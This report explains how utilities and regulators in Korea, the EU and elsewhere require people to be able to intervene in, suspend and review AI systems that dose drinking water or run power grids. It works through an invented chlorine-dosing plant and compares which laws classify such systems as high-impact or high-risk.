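# Human intervention, suspension and override requirements for high-impact AI in energy and drinking-water services

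## What it means to intervene in, suspend and review an AI that runs a utility

Human override requirements for utilities are rules that keep people in charge of an AI system that helps to run an electricity, gas, heat or drinking-water service. People must be able to intervene immediately, suspend the AI while the service continues, and review what happened before the AI resumes control. South Korea's AI Basic Act lists energy supply and drinking-water production among its fields of "high-impact" AI, according to ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law*. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* includes human management and supervision among the resulting duties. The EU's AI Act has a related category, "high-risk" AI. What these three requirements involve in practice depends heavily on how a utility controls its plant.

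### The control layers of a utility

Operational technology is equipment that senses and moves physical things, as distinct from office computing. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to securing such equipment. A sensor takes a measurement, such as the amount of chlorine left in the water. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value it has to hold, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, a pump or a circuit breaker, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. One cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

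Loops also stack, so one loop's result becomes the setpoint of the loop below. The control room is above them, and operators there watch screens and change setpoints. In a water network or power grid, the control room connects to distant sites by radio, telephone line or fibre, through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. The central server polls the sites at intervals, such as the 5 and 60 seconds in NIST's examples. Readings therefore reach operators after a short delay, and the local controllers run the plant in the meantime.

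Protection devices are separate from this chain. A protective relay on a power line can act on its own local programming, without an instruction from the control centre. Some plants also have a safety instrumented system, which uses sensors, logic and valves to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. NIST says these systems are found mostly in chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants, so a water works may not have one. Designers used to keep them physically separate from the ordinary controls. Some newer products let the two communicate, so anyone who connects an AI to the ordinary controls needs to know whether it can also reach the safety system.

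AI can be used at several of these layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies, sorts typical uses by layer.

| Layer | In a water works | In a power network | AI uses, after CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Chlorine analyser, flow meter, dosing pump | Voltage sensors, circuit breakers | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
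| Local controllers | Dosing controller | Generator controller, substation terminal | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| Control room | SCADA screens for the works | SCADA screens for the grid | Early warning of equipment faults |
| Site-wide supervision | Records, maintenance planning | Records, maintenance planning | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
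| Independent protection | Low-chlorine shut-off, where one exists | Protective relays | Large language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions |

Most of these uses only read data. Override becomes pressing when the AI also writes data, sending local controllers the setpoints that an operator or a higher control loop used to send. Removing such an AI leaves those controllers in place, and they will usually keep holding the last setpoint they received unless someone has programmed them otherwise.

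### An invented water works

The plant in this example is invented. Water flows through it at 0.5 cubic metres a second. A pump adds chlorine, and the water then passes through a contact tank of 1,800 cubic metres, where the chlorine has time to kill pathogens. An AI sets the dose, normally 1.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L), and a local controller turns that setpoint into a pump speed. At the normal dose, the pump delivers 0.75 grams of chlorine a second, or 2.7 kilograms an hour.

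The tank matters because disinfection depends mainly on contact time and the residual, which is the concentration of chlorine left after some has reacted, as EFC Network (2025) explains in a training webinar for small utilities. US regulation uses the product of the two, called CT, which is the residual at the tank outlet in mg/L times the contact time in minutes. The invented tank holds 1,800 cubic metres and water flows through it at 0.5 cubic metres a second, so the contact time is 3,600 seconds, or 60 minutes. If 1.0 mg/L of chlorine remained at the outlet, CT would be 60.

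That hour is only nominal, because some of the water takes a shorter path through the tank. PNWS-AWWA's *Baffled by CT* (2023) explains that compliance depends on T10, the time by which a tenth of the flow has passed through. The ratio of T10 to the nominal time is the baffling factor. With a factor of 0.3, the design goal in the project PNWS-AWWA presents, the first tenth of the water would leave the invented tank within 18 minutes, and CT would drop from 60 to 18. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Public Water Systems Permits* page recommends injecting a tracer chemical and timing its arrival to find the true figure, which is more accurate than assuming a factor. The example of the invented plant uses 60 minutes as a round number, although this overstates the tank's effective contact time.

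### Advice, approval and closed loop

A utility can use the same dosing AI in three ways. The AI can advise, showing a recommended dose of, say, 1.7 mg/L on a screen, and the operator enters that value or a different one. It can act after approval, preparing a change that the control system carries out once the operator accepts it. Or it can act in closed loop, sending the new value straight to the controller, which changes the dose without anyone's prior approval.

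In the mildest arrangement, the AI only advises, and grid operators already use it this way. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes tools that give control-room staff recommendations in real time. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) discusses GridOptions, a tool that offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves. Offering several plans is meant to draw on their expertise, since they could only accept or reject a single recommendation.

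Human approval may be a weaker safeguard than it looks. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) reserves it for decisions with grave consequences, such as restoring service after a failure, and makes the person's consent part of the decision itself. But guidance from the University of York points out that if the only relevant knowledge comes from the AI, human control may be illusory and the person ends up clicking "OK". At the invented works, an operator has very little basis for refusing a dose if the screen shows only the AI's summary of the chlorine analyser and they can't read the analyser directly.

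A closed-loop AI acts without waiting for a person to review its decision. CISA urges caution because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them", and advises utilities to limit an AI's active control where no human is in the loop. Sharma and Pursiainen accept closed loop more readily and distinguish two cases. In steady operation, a supervisor watches and can take back control. When load must be balanced within milliseconds, no person can react in time, so safety has to come from limits and safeguards that engineers build in beforehand. The two positions overlap, since CISA also recommends safety thresholds that bring a person back in where an AI is changing control logic. They still disagree about how much routine work an AI should do unattended, and the answer probably differs between dosing chlorine and responding to a grid fault.

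Here, "closed loop" means only that nobody approves the AI's output before it changes the plant. NIST uses the term for any loop in which the output feeds back to the input, so an ordinary dosing controller that corrects itself from a chlorine reading is closed loop even without AI. A single system may also mix the three ways, advising on one valve and controlling another. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which a person and an AI act on the plant in parallel. This works only if both have reliable information about which of them is doing what.

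### Intervention, override, suspension and review

A person intervenes when they change or block one particular AI action while the AI stays in service. For example, the operator at the invented works refuses the AI's planned cut to 0.9 mg/L. An override is an intervention in which the person's command replaces the AI's and holds until the person releases it. Systems can easily fail to hold the command. If the operator enters 1.5 mg/L, and five minutes later the AI recalculates and writes 0.9 again, the operator has intervened but the plant has no working override.

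Suspension temporarily removes the AI from control while the service continues by other means. If the AI has a single output, an overridden AI and a suspended one may look identical on the screen. When the operator releases manual control, an overridden AI regains control of the dose at once, but a suspended AI cannot do so until someone restores its route to the controller. Review means examining what the AI did and why, and deciding whether and how it returns to service.

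Intervention, suspension and review can each occur without the others. A monitoring program can suspend the AI without human intervention, and CISA asks utilities to set thresholds at which the plant defaults to non-AI control. A night shift can suspend the AI and the morning shift can switch it back on without a review, so the same fault can recur. Engineers can review a month of logs from an AI that nobody has ever suspended. An operator can override the AI's dose setting every evening for a year without anyone investigating why it is wrong.

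The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, also separates the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output from the power to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". The article does not use the words "suspension" or "review". In a utility, reversing an output does not always undo its physical effects. An operator can reverse a setpoint in seconds but cannot recall under-treated water that has left the works.

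*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, which pauses or stops a software agent, from takeover, in which the user assumes control of the task, and asks what should happen to actions already under way. The system might abort at once, finish the current step or roll back. This choice matters on a power network because an AI that is moving a district from one line to another may have opened one breaker and not yet closed the next, and stopping it then would leave the district without power. Whoever designs the stop function has to decide in advance which steps the system may finish.

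"Oversight" is a looser term than any of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance on automated decisions defines it as monitoring, evaluation and the ability to intervene (EDPS, 2025). *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) reports a narrower usage, in which control requires both observation and the capacity for direct action, while oversight may involve no intervention. Under that usage, a utility could satisfy a demand for oversight with a dashboard that has no connection to the dosing pump. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for planned NIST guidance, lists harmonising key definitions among its tasks. Because the definitions are still unsettled, it is safer to ask what the operator can physically do than which word the documents use.

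### The AI can stop, but the service cannot

Suppose the operator of the invented works distrusts the AI and cuts its power. Water still arrives at half a cubic metre a second, and it still needs chlorine. If the controller holds its last setpoint, it may be holding the value that worried the operator. If it cuts the dose to zero when the AI's signal disappears, 30 cubic metres of undosed water enter the tank every minute. The operator could shut the inlet, but then the town starts to draw down whatever treated water is stored.

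NIST notes that many operational technology processes are continuous, that operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, and that rebooting a component, as one might in an office, is usually unacceptable. A power grid tolerates interruption even less, because supply has to match demand at every moment. An operator who suspends an AI that schedules generators needs another way to schedule them straight away.

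Every stop needs a fallback, the control arrangement that takes over when the AI is suspended. It may be a fixed setting, a conventional controller or manual operation. The fallback must bring the plant or network to a safe state and hold it there. A safe state is a condition in which no one is in danger and which does not depend on the AI. The safe state for a factory press is standstill, but for a water works it is more likely to be continued flow at a known dose. At the invented plant, the obvious candidate is a fixed dose of 1.5 mg/L.

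Even a fixed chlorine dose is safe only for a while. According to EFC Network, turbidity, temperature, pH and reducing compounds also affect disinfection. After a storm, the incoming water may use up more chlorine, so the same dose leaves a smaller residual. A fixed dose therefore needs a person or a second controller to watch the residual and correct it if needed.

Guidance on AI in infrastructure largely agrees on the need for a fallback. CISA wants AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations" and asks for mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual control. Leyli-abadi and colleagues require that a fully AI-controlled system can drop to lower levels of automation after a fault. *Assured autonomy* (2025) treats monitoring and fallback as part of the design, and observes that power systems already have telemetry, alarms and protection logic. These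 provide only part of the fallback needed. A relay can disconnect an overloaded line but cannot draw up the next hour's generation schedule, so if the AI was doing the scheduling, an operator or another system must be ready to take over.

The matter is less settled for general-purpose software agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a top level of autonomy at which the user can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch, and it lists as an open question what happens after someone uses the switch. A utility needs the answer before it connects the AI. The handover of control also needs to be designed, and the scope of ISO's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers both the process and the cost of that transfer.

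An AI that only advises also needs a fallback, though a simpler one. Operators can go back to working out the dose themselves, as long as they still know how. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so a utility can gradually lose its fallback even if its equipment stays the same.

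## Deciding whether a system falls under the duty

A utility may run dozens of AI systems, but legal override duties apply to only some of them. South Korea and the EU both leave the initial classification to the companies concerned. Under Korean law, companies first consider the field in which the AI is used and then how badly it could harm people, while under EU law they consider whether it works as a safety component.

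### Korea: the field of use

A system is high-impact under the AI Basic Act if it is used in a field on the statutory list and may seriously affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights. The science ministry reproduces the list in *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), its guideline on AI impact assessment. The list has ten named fields and a clause for adding others by decree. It refers to the "supply" of energy and the "production process" for drinking water.

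That difference in wording could decide whether a system falls under the duty. "Supply" naturally includes the network that carries electricity or gas to customers, while "production", on an ordinary reading, ends where treated water leaves the works. The chlorine doser at the invented works is plainly part of a production process, but an AI that runs pumps in the town's pipe network may not be. A utility that treats such an AI as outside the duty should write down its reasoning, because the ministry could read "production" more broadly.

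An AI system's field depends on what the system does, regardless of the company's industry. 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a legal column, gives the example of a car-parts maker that enters the recruitment field by using AI to screen job applicants. A water company that screened applicants with AI would have to check its screening system as well as its dosing system.

*How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026), a practitioner's checklist, suggests asking whether the AI influences major decisions or operations in energy supply, or safety or quality decisions in drinking-water production. These questions are unofficial, but the ministry has its own determination guideline. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* dates the current revision to 29 January 2026, a week after the Act took effect. *South Korean Ministry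 of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the 2025 draft as having criteria and worked examples for each field, including energy and drinking water. An operator should compare its system with the examples in the current revision before relying on any checklist. The guideline is not binding, and courts would settle a dispute.

A small model can be high-impact too. In the drafts that Baker Botts summarises, the threshold of 10^26 computing operations mentioned in some accounts of the Act applies to separate safety duties for very large models.

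It is less clear who has to carry out the review. Article 33 of the Act gives the task to the "AI business operator", which either develops and provides AI or uses a developer's AI to provide an AI product or service. The ministry's impact-assessment guideline illustrates the roles with software for assessing pupils. The company that offers the software is a business operator, the school is a user, and the pupil is an affected person. By the same logic, if a waterworks buys a dosing AI, the vendor has to do the review, the waterworks is a user, and the residents are affected people.

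The analogy does not hold when a utility builds an AI and runs it only inside its own works. Ministry official Siseop Shim said in January 2026 that a company must provide AI services or products to count as an operator, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation*. Whether tap water from an AI-run works is such a product is debatable. In November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won was still complaining that the Act leaves unclear who bears which duties, according to 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. The cautious course is for the utility to do its own review and secure a right to the vendor's findings and supporting documents in the purchase contract. 정 recommends such a clause to any company that brings in outside AI.

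### Korea: seriousness, and how much a human counts

A system in a listed field still has to pass the test of seriousness. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm's account of the draft guideline, the assessor looks at the system's purpose, functions and context of use, and judges how essential the threatened rights are and how much the AI increases the risk to them. The assessor uses measured indicators but does not rely on them alone, and also considers the system's benefits and social acceptability.

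The column by 정 lists more concrete factors: how far the danger reaches, how grave and how frequent it is, what happens when the AI malfunctions, and how much a person actually intervenes. At the invented works, the flow of half a cubic metre a second is 43,200 cubic metres a day, enough for roughly 200,000 people at 200 litres each. A dosing fault could reach all of them, and some would drink the water before anyone noticed. The doser therefore rates about as high on reach and gravity as any system a water utility runs.

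Accounts conflict on whether human involvement keeps an AI from being classed as high-impact. At the January briefing, Shim said that an AI is not high-impact if a human is involved in controlling the process, and gave the example of a bank employee who reviews the AI's output and makes the final decision on a loan. Read literally, that would exclude any dosing AI whose recommendations need an operator's approval.

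According to the column, human involvement is one factor among several, and the defence that "a person makes the final decision" is unlikely to help much. If staff copy the AI's ranking of job applicants, a human name on the approval form is unlikely to make the impact less serious. If the process offers only an approve button, its records may even show that the involvement was a formality. The column dates from August 2026 and discusses the guideline, while Shim spoke nine days before the ministry revised it, so the column is probably the safer basis for planning. The two views agree when the employee actually reviews the output. An operator who reads the chlorine analyser directly and sometimes refuses the AI's dose has a decent argument that the system falls outside the duty, but the argument is poor if the operator sees only the AI's own summary.

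### Korea: asking the ministry

The prior review is compulsory, and the company should document it even when it concludes that the system is not high-impact. Without a record of which AI it compared with which field and why it judged the impact minor, it cannot prove that it did the review. If the company is still unsure, it can ask the science minister to confirm whether the system is high-impact. The ministry opened an online channel for these requests on the day the Act took effect, and it expects applicants to have reached their own view first.

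The impact-assessment guideline quotes the procedure from the draft decree. The company submits outlines of the product and the training data, along with material that shows how people use the system and what it produces. The minister considers the field, the gravity and frequency of the risk, the company's own review and any advice from an expert committee. The minister must reply within 30 days but can extend this once by up to 30 more. A company that disagrees has 10 days to ask the minister to reconsider. The minister must then consult the expert committee and answer within another 30 days. A contested case could therefore take about 100 days, and a utility should allow for that in its schedule before it commissions a new controller.

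A free support desk also offers advice, but this does not replace a ruling. By late September 2026 the desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about the Act's transparency duties, and companies were still unsure how to apply the high-impact criteria, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. The ministry has begun another revision of the guideline, which it aims to publish in January 2027, or by the middle of the year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). Companies may therefore soon need to review a classification made in December 2026.

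### The EU: what counts as a safety component

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is part of a regulated product that needs a third-party conformity assessment, or if it has a use listed in Annex III. For utilities, the relevant Annex III entry is usually critical infrastructure, which includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

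The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) interpret that definition. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and describes its examples as not exhaustive. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of that version in early December. Secure Privacy expects market regulators to start from the guidelines anyway, so a company that departs from them needs to document its reasons carefully.

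McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, lists three conditions that a system must meet together:

- The provider intends it as a safety component.
- Its use concerns the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- The authorities have designated the deployer, here the utility, as a "critical entity" under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

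Because of the designation requirement, the same dosing AI could be high-risk at a large city's waterworks but not at a small town's waterworks that nobody has designated. The vendor may not know which customers are designated, since a utility need not disclose its status. Without disclosing it, the utility can ask for high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

The draft also reads "safety component" narrowly. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would lead to physical harm or property damage. It may do so by detecting dangerous situations or critical maintenance needs, by preventing, limiting or mitigating harm, or by supervising another system that performs a safety function. Systems that only inform, organise or optimise fall outside, as do those used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission has published examples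 with its reasons, and those closest to a utility's work are these:

| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Reason or intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water-pressure monitoring system | Yes | Safety component in drinking-water distribution |
| Prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Safety component in drinking-water distribution |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical grid functions |
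| Energy-demand forecast for optimising the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems keep working independently |
| Outage warning to a grid control centre | No | One precaution among several; it does not act by itself |
| Anomaly analysis used to improve grid operation later | No | Only enriches human decisions |
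| Forecast of grid imbalances, with human supervision | No | No direct link to potential harm |

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category, for instance when they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. This exemption probably won't help many utilities. The law firm McCann FitzGerald argues that a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than the exemption allows, and Cuatrecasas, another law firm, notes that an AI system producing a specific recommendation does not count as preparatory.

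### How well the line holds

Some of these results are easy to accept. If an AI pressure sensor misses a burst main, pumps may keep feeding the leak and customers may lose supply. If a demand forecast is 5% too high, the grid operator schedules too much generation and pays for the excess, but ordinary controls keep supply and demand in balance.

Detection systems are harder to classify. The Commission excludes the outage-warning system partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. But the system can also fail to warn of an outage, and an operator who has come to expect warnings may assume the grid is healthy when none comes, and so not switch loads in time. The Commission does consider missed detections in another example, an AI that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides. It classifies that system as high-risk because, if the AI fails, a potential collapse could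 go undetected and endanger the people there. The same reasoning would make at least some outage-warning systems high-risk.

The three grid examples that involve anomalies are also hard to tell apart in practice. A tool that supports decisions about grid stability and shutdown is high-risk. A tool that warns the control centre, which may then switch loads, is not high-risk, and neither is one that finds anomalies for an operator to check as a basis for later improvements. A vendor could sell nearly the same software for all three purposes. The classification would then depend on the intended use stated in the vendor's documents, even if the control room used the tool differently.

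If a water works has an independent low-chlorine shut-off, a vendor could argue that its dosing AI only saves chemicals and so falls outside the duty. Accepting this argument would give utilities a reason to install proper protection, but it holds only if the shut-off is really independent. Suppose the AI at the invented works aims for a residual of 1.0 mg/L at the tank outlet, the shut-off trips below 0.5 mg/L, and both use the same analyser. If the analyser drifts and reads 0.4 mg/L too high, the AI will settle at a true residual of 0.6 mg/L, which cuts the nominal CT from 60 to 36. The same fault would keep the shut-off from tripping until the true residual fell below 0.1 mg/L, so the shut-off would not justify exempting the AI.

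The draft is weakest in its treatment of the system that forecasts grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the operator and market players, affect grid stability and so disrupt supply, but it still excludes the system because the harm would come through their decisions. Korea's test of seriousness can cover such indirect harm because its criteria include the effects of a malfunction and how much people really intervene, though its results are harder to predict.

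### The dispute over scope

The main argument for a narrow scope is that it lets engineers concentrate on the systems that most need attention. Classification brings duties such as risk management and documentation, which in the EU apply to these systems from December 2027. If every load forecast and maintenance tool carried those duties, engineers would spend time documenting systems whose errors ordinary controls already contain. A utility might also decide not to install an outage warning system, leaving its control room worse off than with an imperfect one. Korean officials describe their Act as imposing only the minimum necessary obligations, and some in the country's industry objected that regulation would hinder competitiveness, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported before the Act took effect.

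Civil society groups in Korea made the opposite complaint. The Centre reports that they called the regulation "virtually non-existent", and many critics found its definition of covered systems far too narrow. For utilities, the best argument for their view is that staff can come to rely more on a system while its legal role stays the same. A forecast that began as one input among several may become the only one staff consult. Nobody has changed the software or its intended purpose, so nothing prompts a new classification. The EU's designation condition is open to a different objection, since badly disinfected water is just as harmful in a town whose utility is not a critical entity.

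The narrow scope is easier to defend for the paperwork than for the ability to stop the system. A full compliance file for a pump optimiser may be poor value, but a tested way to switch it off and keep the plant running is much cheaper, and the plant needs one whatever the optimiser's legal classification. A utility can use that classification to decide which systems get the full file. To decide which systems need a stop and a fallback, it should ask whether the AI can change how the plant runs without prior approval, and whether the control room could still do its job if the AI's output disappeared.

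### Four systems under both regimes

The classifications below assume that the utility is a designated critical entity in the EU and that someone counts as the AI business operator in Korea. They are inferences from the tests, except for the EU classification of the forecaster, which is one of the Commission's own examples.

| System | Korea | EU, under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI doser, closed loop | High-impact, very likely | High-risk, probably |
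| Pump scheduler | Probably not high-impact | Not high-risk if it only saves energy |
| Grid-imbalance forecaster | Uncertain; depends on how people use it | Not high-risk |
| AI that switches network equipment | High-impact, very likely | High-risk, probably |

The AI doser fairly clearly falls under the Korean duty, because it helps produce drinking water, a fault could harm many people, and nobody approves its output. The EU case is harder to make because the draft stresses the physical integrity of infrastructure, and too little chlorine doesn't damage pipes. But the Act's definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure endangers people, and the Commission counts an AI that predicts sewage overflow as a safety component because overflow can affect drinking water. The Commission also treats an AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that analyses traffic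 without triggering any changes. A closed-loop doser is much closer to the traffic-light system, because it changes the dose itself.

A plant may contain several systems that need to be assessed separately. K-water, Korea's public water company, completed a pilot of an autonomously operated purification plant at Hwaseong in April 2022. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* lists four core technologies there: autonomous operation, energy management, predictive maintenance and video safety monitoring. The autonomous operation resembles the doser and is the obvious candidate for the high-impact category. The case for including the maintenance forecasts is much weaker, even though they serve the same plant.

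Suppose an AI schedules the pumps that refill a town's storage tank so that they run when electricity is cheap. In Korea the pumps may lie outside the "production process", and if a simple level switch starts them whenever the tank runs low, the possible harm is limited. In the EU the scheduler counts as optimisation. Both answers become doubtful if the AI also has to maintain pressure in the pipes, since low pressure can let contaminated groundwater in. The system would then be doing part of the job that makes the pressure sensor high-risk.

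The European Commission's example of a grid-imbalance forecaster assumes a human supervisor and a forecast that supports planning, for instance at 15-minute intervals. In Korea, the system falls within energy supply, so the operator has to assess how serious its impact could be and keep a record. If planners compare the forecast with other information, the operator has a good case for treating the system as outside the duty. That case largely disappears if the forecast feeds straight into automatic dispatch, which sets the output of generators, and the Commission's example no longer applies either.

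An AI that opens and closes breakers on an electricity network can cut off a district or energise a line on which people are working. In Korea, it is in a listed field and could cause grave harm. In the EU, an AI that isolates faults performs a safety function because it limits harm. An AI meant only to reduce energy losses, which a vendor might call an optimiser, operates the same breakers, and a wrong command from it would be just as dangerous. Operator approval of each switching plan might change whether the system falls under the duty in Korea, if the operator can check the plan against independent readings. Approval matters less in the EU, because the draft treats even some decision support as high-risk when it concerns grid stability or shutdown.

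## What the law requires and who may order a stop

A utility with a legal duty covering its AI needs to know what that duty requires, including who must build the stop mechanism and who must use it. In some countries, an official can also order its use. The table covers the main laws, and one US bill, that could affect an energy or water utility, as of 5 December 2026.

| Law | Who must build the stop | Who must use it | Who may order a stop | Trigger | Binding now? |
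|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, AI Basic Act, Articles 34 and 40 | Nobody expressly | The operator's human overseer, by implication | Science minister, only to end a breach | Breach of the Act | Yes, with a grace period for fines |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Nobody; the minister may recommend it | Developer, user or service provider | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Yes |
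| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Provider | Overseers whom the deployer assigns | No public authority | The overseer's judgement | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Not covered | Deployer | No order needed | Reason to think that use as instructed may pose a risk | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 82 | Not covered | Company responsible for the system | National market surveillance authority | Official finding of a risk | Formally yes, with little effect before December 2027 |
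| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | Developer and provider, by implication | Developer and provider | Competent state agency | Serious incident | Yes, with a transition for older systems |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act | Largest AI companies | The same companies | Secretary of Homeland Security | Serious incident, as the bill defines it | No |

None of these laws combines immediate intervention, suspension and review in a single duty. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reproduces the Korean, EU and Vietnamese articles on stopping, and their wording leaves more decisions to the utility than headlines about "kill switches" suggest.

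### Korea: oversight without a named stop

For high-impact systems, Article 34 of the AI Basic Act requires AI business operators to manage risks, explain the AI's results as far as is technically possible, protect users, provide human management and oversight, and keep documents that prove they have done so. The article does not mention a stop button, a shutdown or a time limit for intervening. Perez points out that nobody can oversee a system or respond to an accident without being able to stop it, yet the Act nowhere requires that ability.

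Article 27 of the enforcement decree adds that the operator must publish the name and contact details of the person who oversees the AI, and keep evidence of its measures for five years. The science ministry reproduces these details in its guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (2026).

The same article lets a utility rely on its vendor's compliance for some duties, but not for human oversight. If the vendor has already dealt with risk management, explanation and user protection, and the utility makes no major change to what the system does, the utility counts as having dealt with them too. A waterworks that counts as an AI business operator still has to arrange its own oversight, even if the system comes fully documented. It can ask the vendor for the material it needs, but the vendor only has to make an effort to cooperate.

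The ministry released the guideline on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. The guideline is interpretive and creates no further binding duties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology released guidelines on obligations* (2026). The guideline's question-and-answer section is the closest thing Korea has to a rule on immediate intervention. Operators need not watch an AI around the clock. They can choose constant or exceptional intervention according to the risk, and can give the job to existing staff. For the ministry, what matters is whether they have clearly defined the authority and criteria for intervening at once when something abnormal happens.

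At the invented water works, such a definition could be one written rule that lets the shift operator switch the doser to its fixed 1.5 mg/L, without calling a manager, whenever the residual at the tank outlet falls below a stated value. The ministry also links the oversight duty to the EU's Article 14, NIST's risk management framework, and a Korean development guide that recommends a "safe mode". All three include some way of stopping or limiting an AI. A utility that followed the guideline closely would therefore build a stop, although the Act does not expressly require one.

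The state's power to intervene comes from Article 40, which lets the science minister investigate a suspected breach and order the operator to cease or correct any breach found. An operator that ignores the order risks an administrative fine. The minister could, for example, order a company to stop providing a high-impact system until it has assigned someone to oversee it. But Article 40 does not let the minister order a doser switched off for under-dosing the water if the doser has a named overseer and a complete file.

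The ministry has also promised a grace period on fines of at least a year from January 2026, so a utility that breaches Article 34 in December 2026 would be breaking the law but is unlikely to be fined. The Act itself may change. In an August 2026 submission, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, referred to continuing work on revising the Act and asked the ministry to postpone a related notice on AI safety until that work is finished.

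### Korea's older emergency shutdown

A Korean law that predates the AI Basic Act provides a power to stop a running system. Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, as revised in 2020, lets the head of any central administrative agency request an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to.

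Article 60 probably covers utilities more easily than the newer AI Basic Act does, because it applies to anyone who develops or "utilizes" intelligent information technology or provides services with it. A waterworks that runs a dosing AI only inside its own plant may not be an AI business operator under that Act, but it clearly uses the technology.

The law's weak point is that nobody has to build the shutdown function in advance. The minister may publish minimum protection measures, including the details of an emergency shutdown, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. The ministry's own guideline on operators' duties therefore describes these measures as less compulsory than the duties in the AI Basic Act. An agency could request a shutdown at a plant where nobody has prepared one. A utility without a working fallback might then argue that it has good cause to refuse, because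 cutting off the AI would leave the water undosed.

Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated institution supports it. The article does not specify which agency should act, or whether that agency should call the vendor or the utility. The AI Basic Act does little to fix this, since it mentions the emergency shutdown only once, in a provision that supports research into how to implement it. A utility can reduce the confusion by agreeing with its ministry beforehand on who would call whom, and telling the ministry what the plant does when the AI stops.

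### The EU: who builds the stop and who uses it

The EU has the most explicit rule on building a stop function into AI systems. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that lets its overseers intervene, or halt it in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure. The provider must also describe the oversight measures in its instructions for use. The utility, as deployer, chooses the overseers, and Article 26(2) requires it to pick people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

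The Act does not define a safe state or explain how to reach one. In a waterworks, the vendor supplies the software, but a safe state is a condition of the plant. A vendor could arguably satisfy the wording with a button that freezes the AI, even if the utility does not know how its dosing controller will respond. The purchase contract should therefore specify what the plant must do after an operator presses the button, and which company is responsible for making that happen.

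Under Article 25, a utility also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A utility that adapted a vendor's energy-saving pump optimiser to control chlorine would probably become the provider and would then have to build the stop. The original developer must give the new provider reasonable technical access, but the Act refers here to conformity assessment and does not mention stopping. Perez observes that the duty to build the stop can end up with the party that is less able to stop the system.

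Article 26(5) requires the utility to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the utility has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use, even if no harm has occurred, and it needs no permission to do so. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

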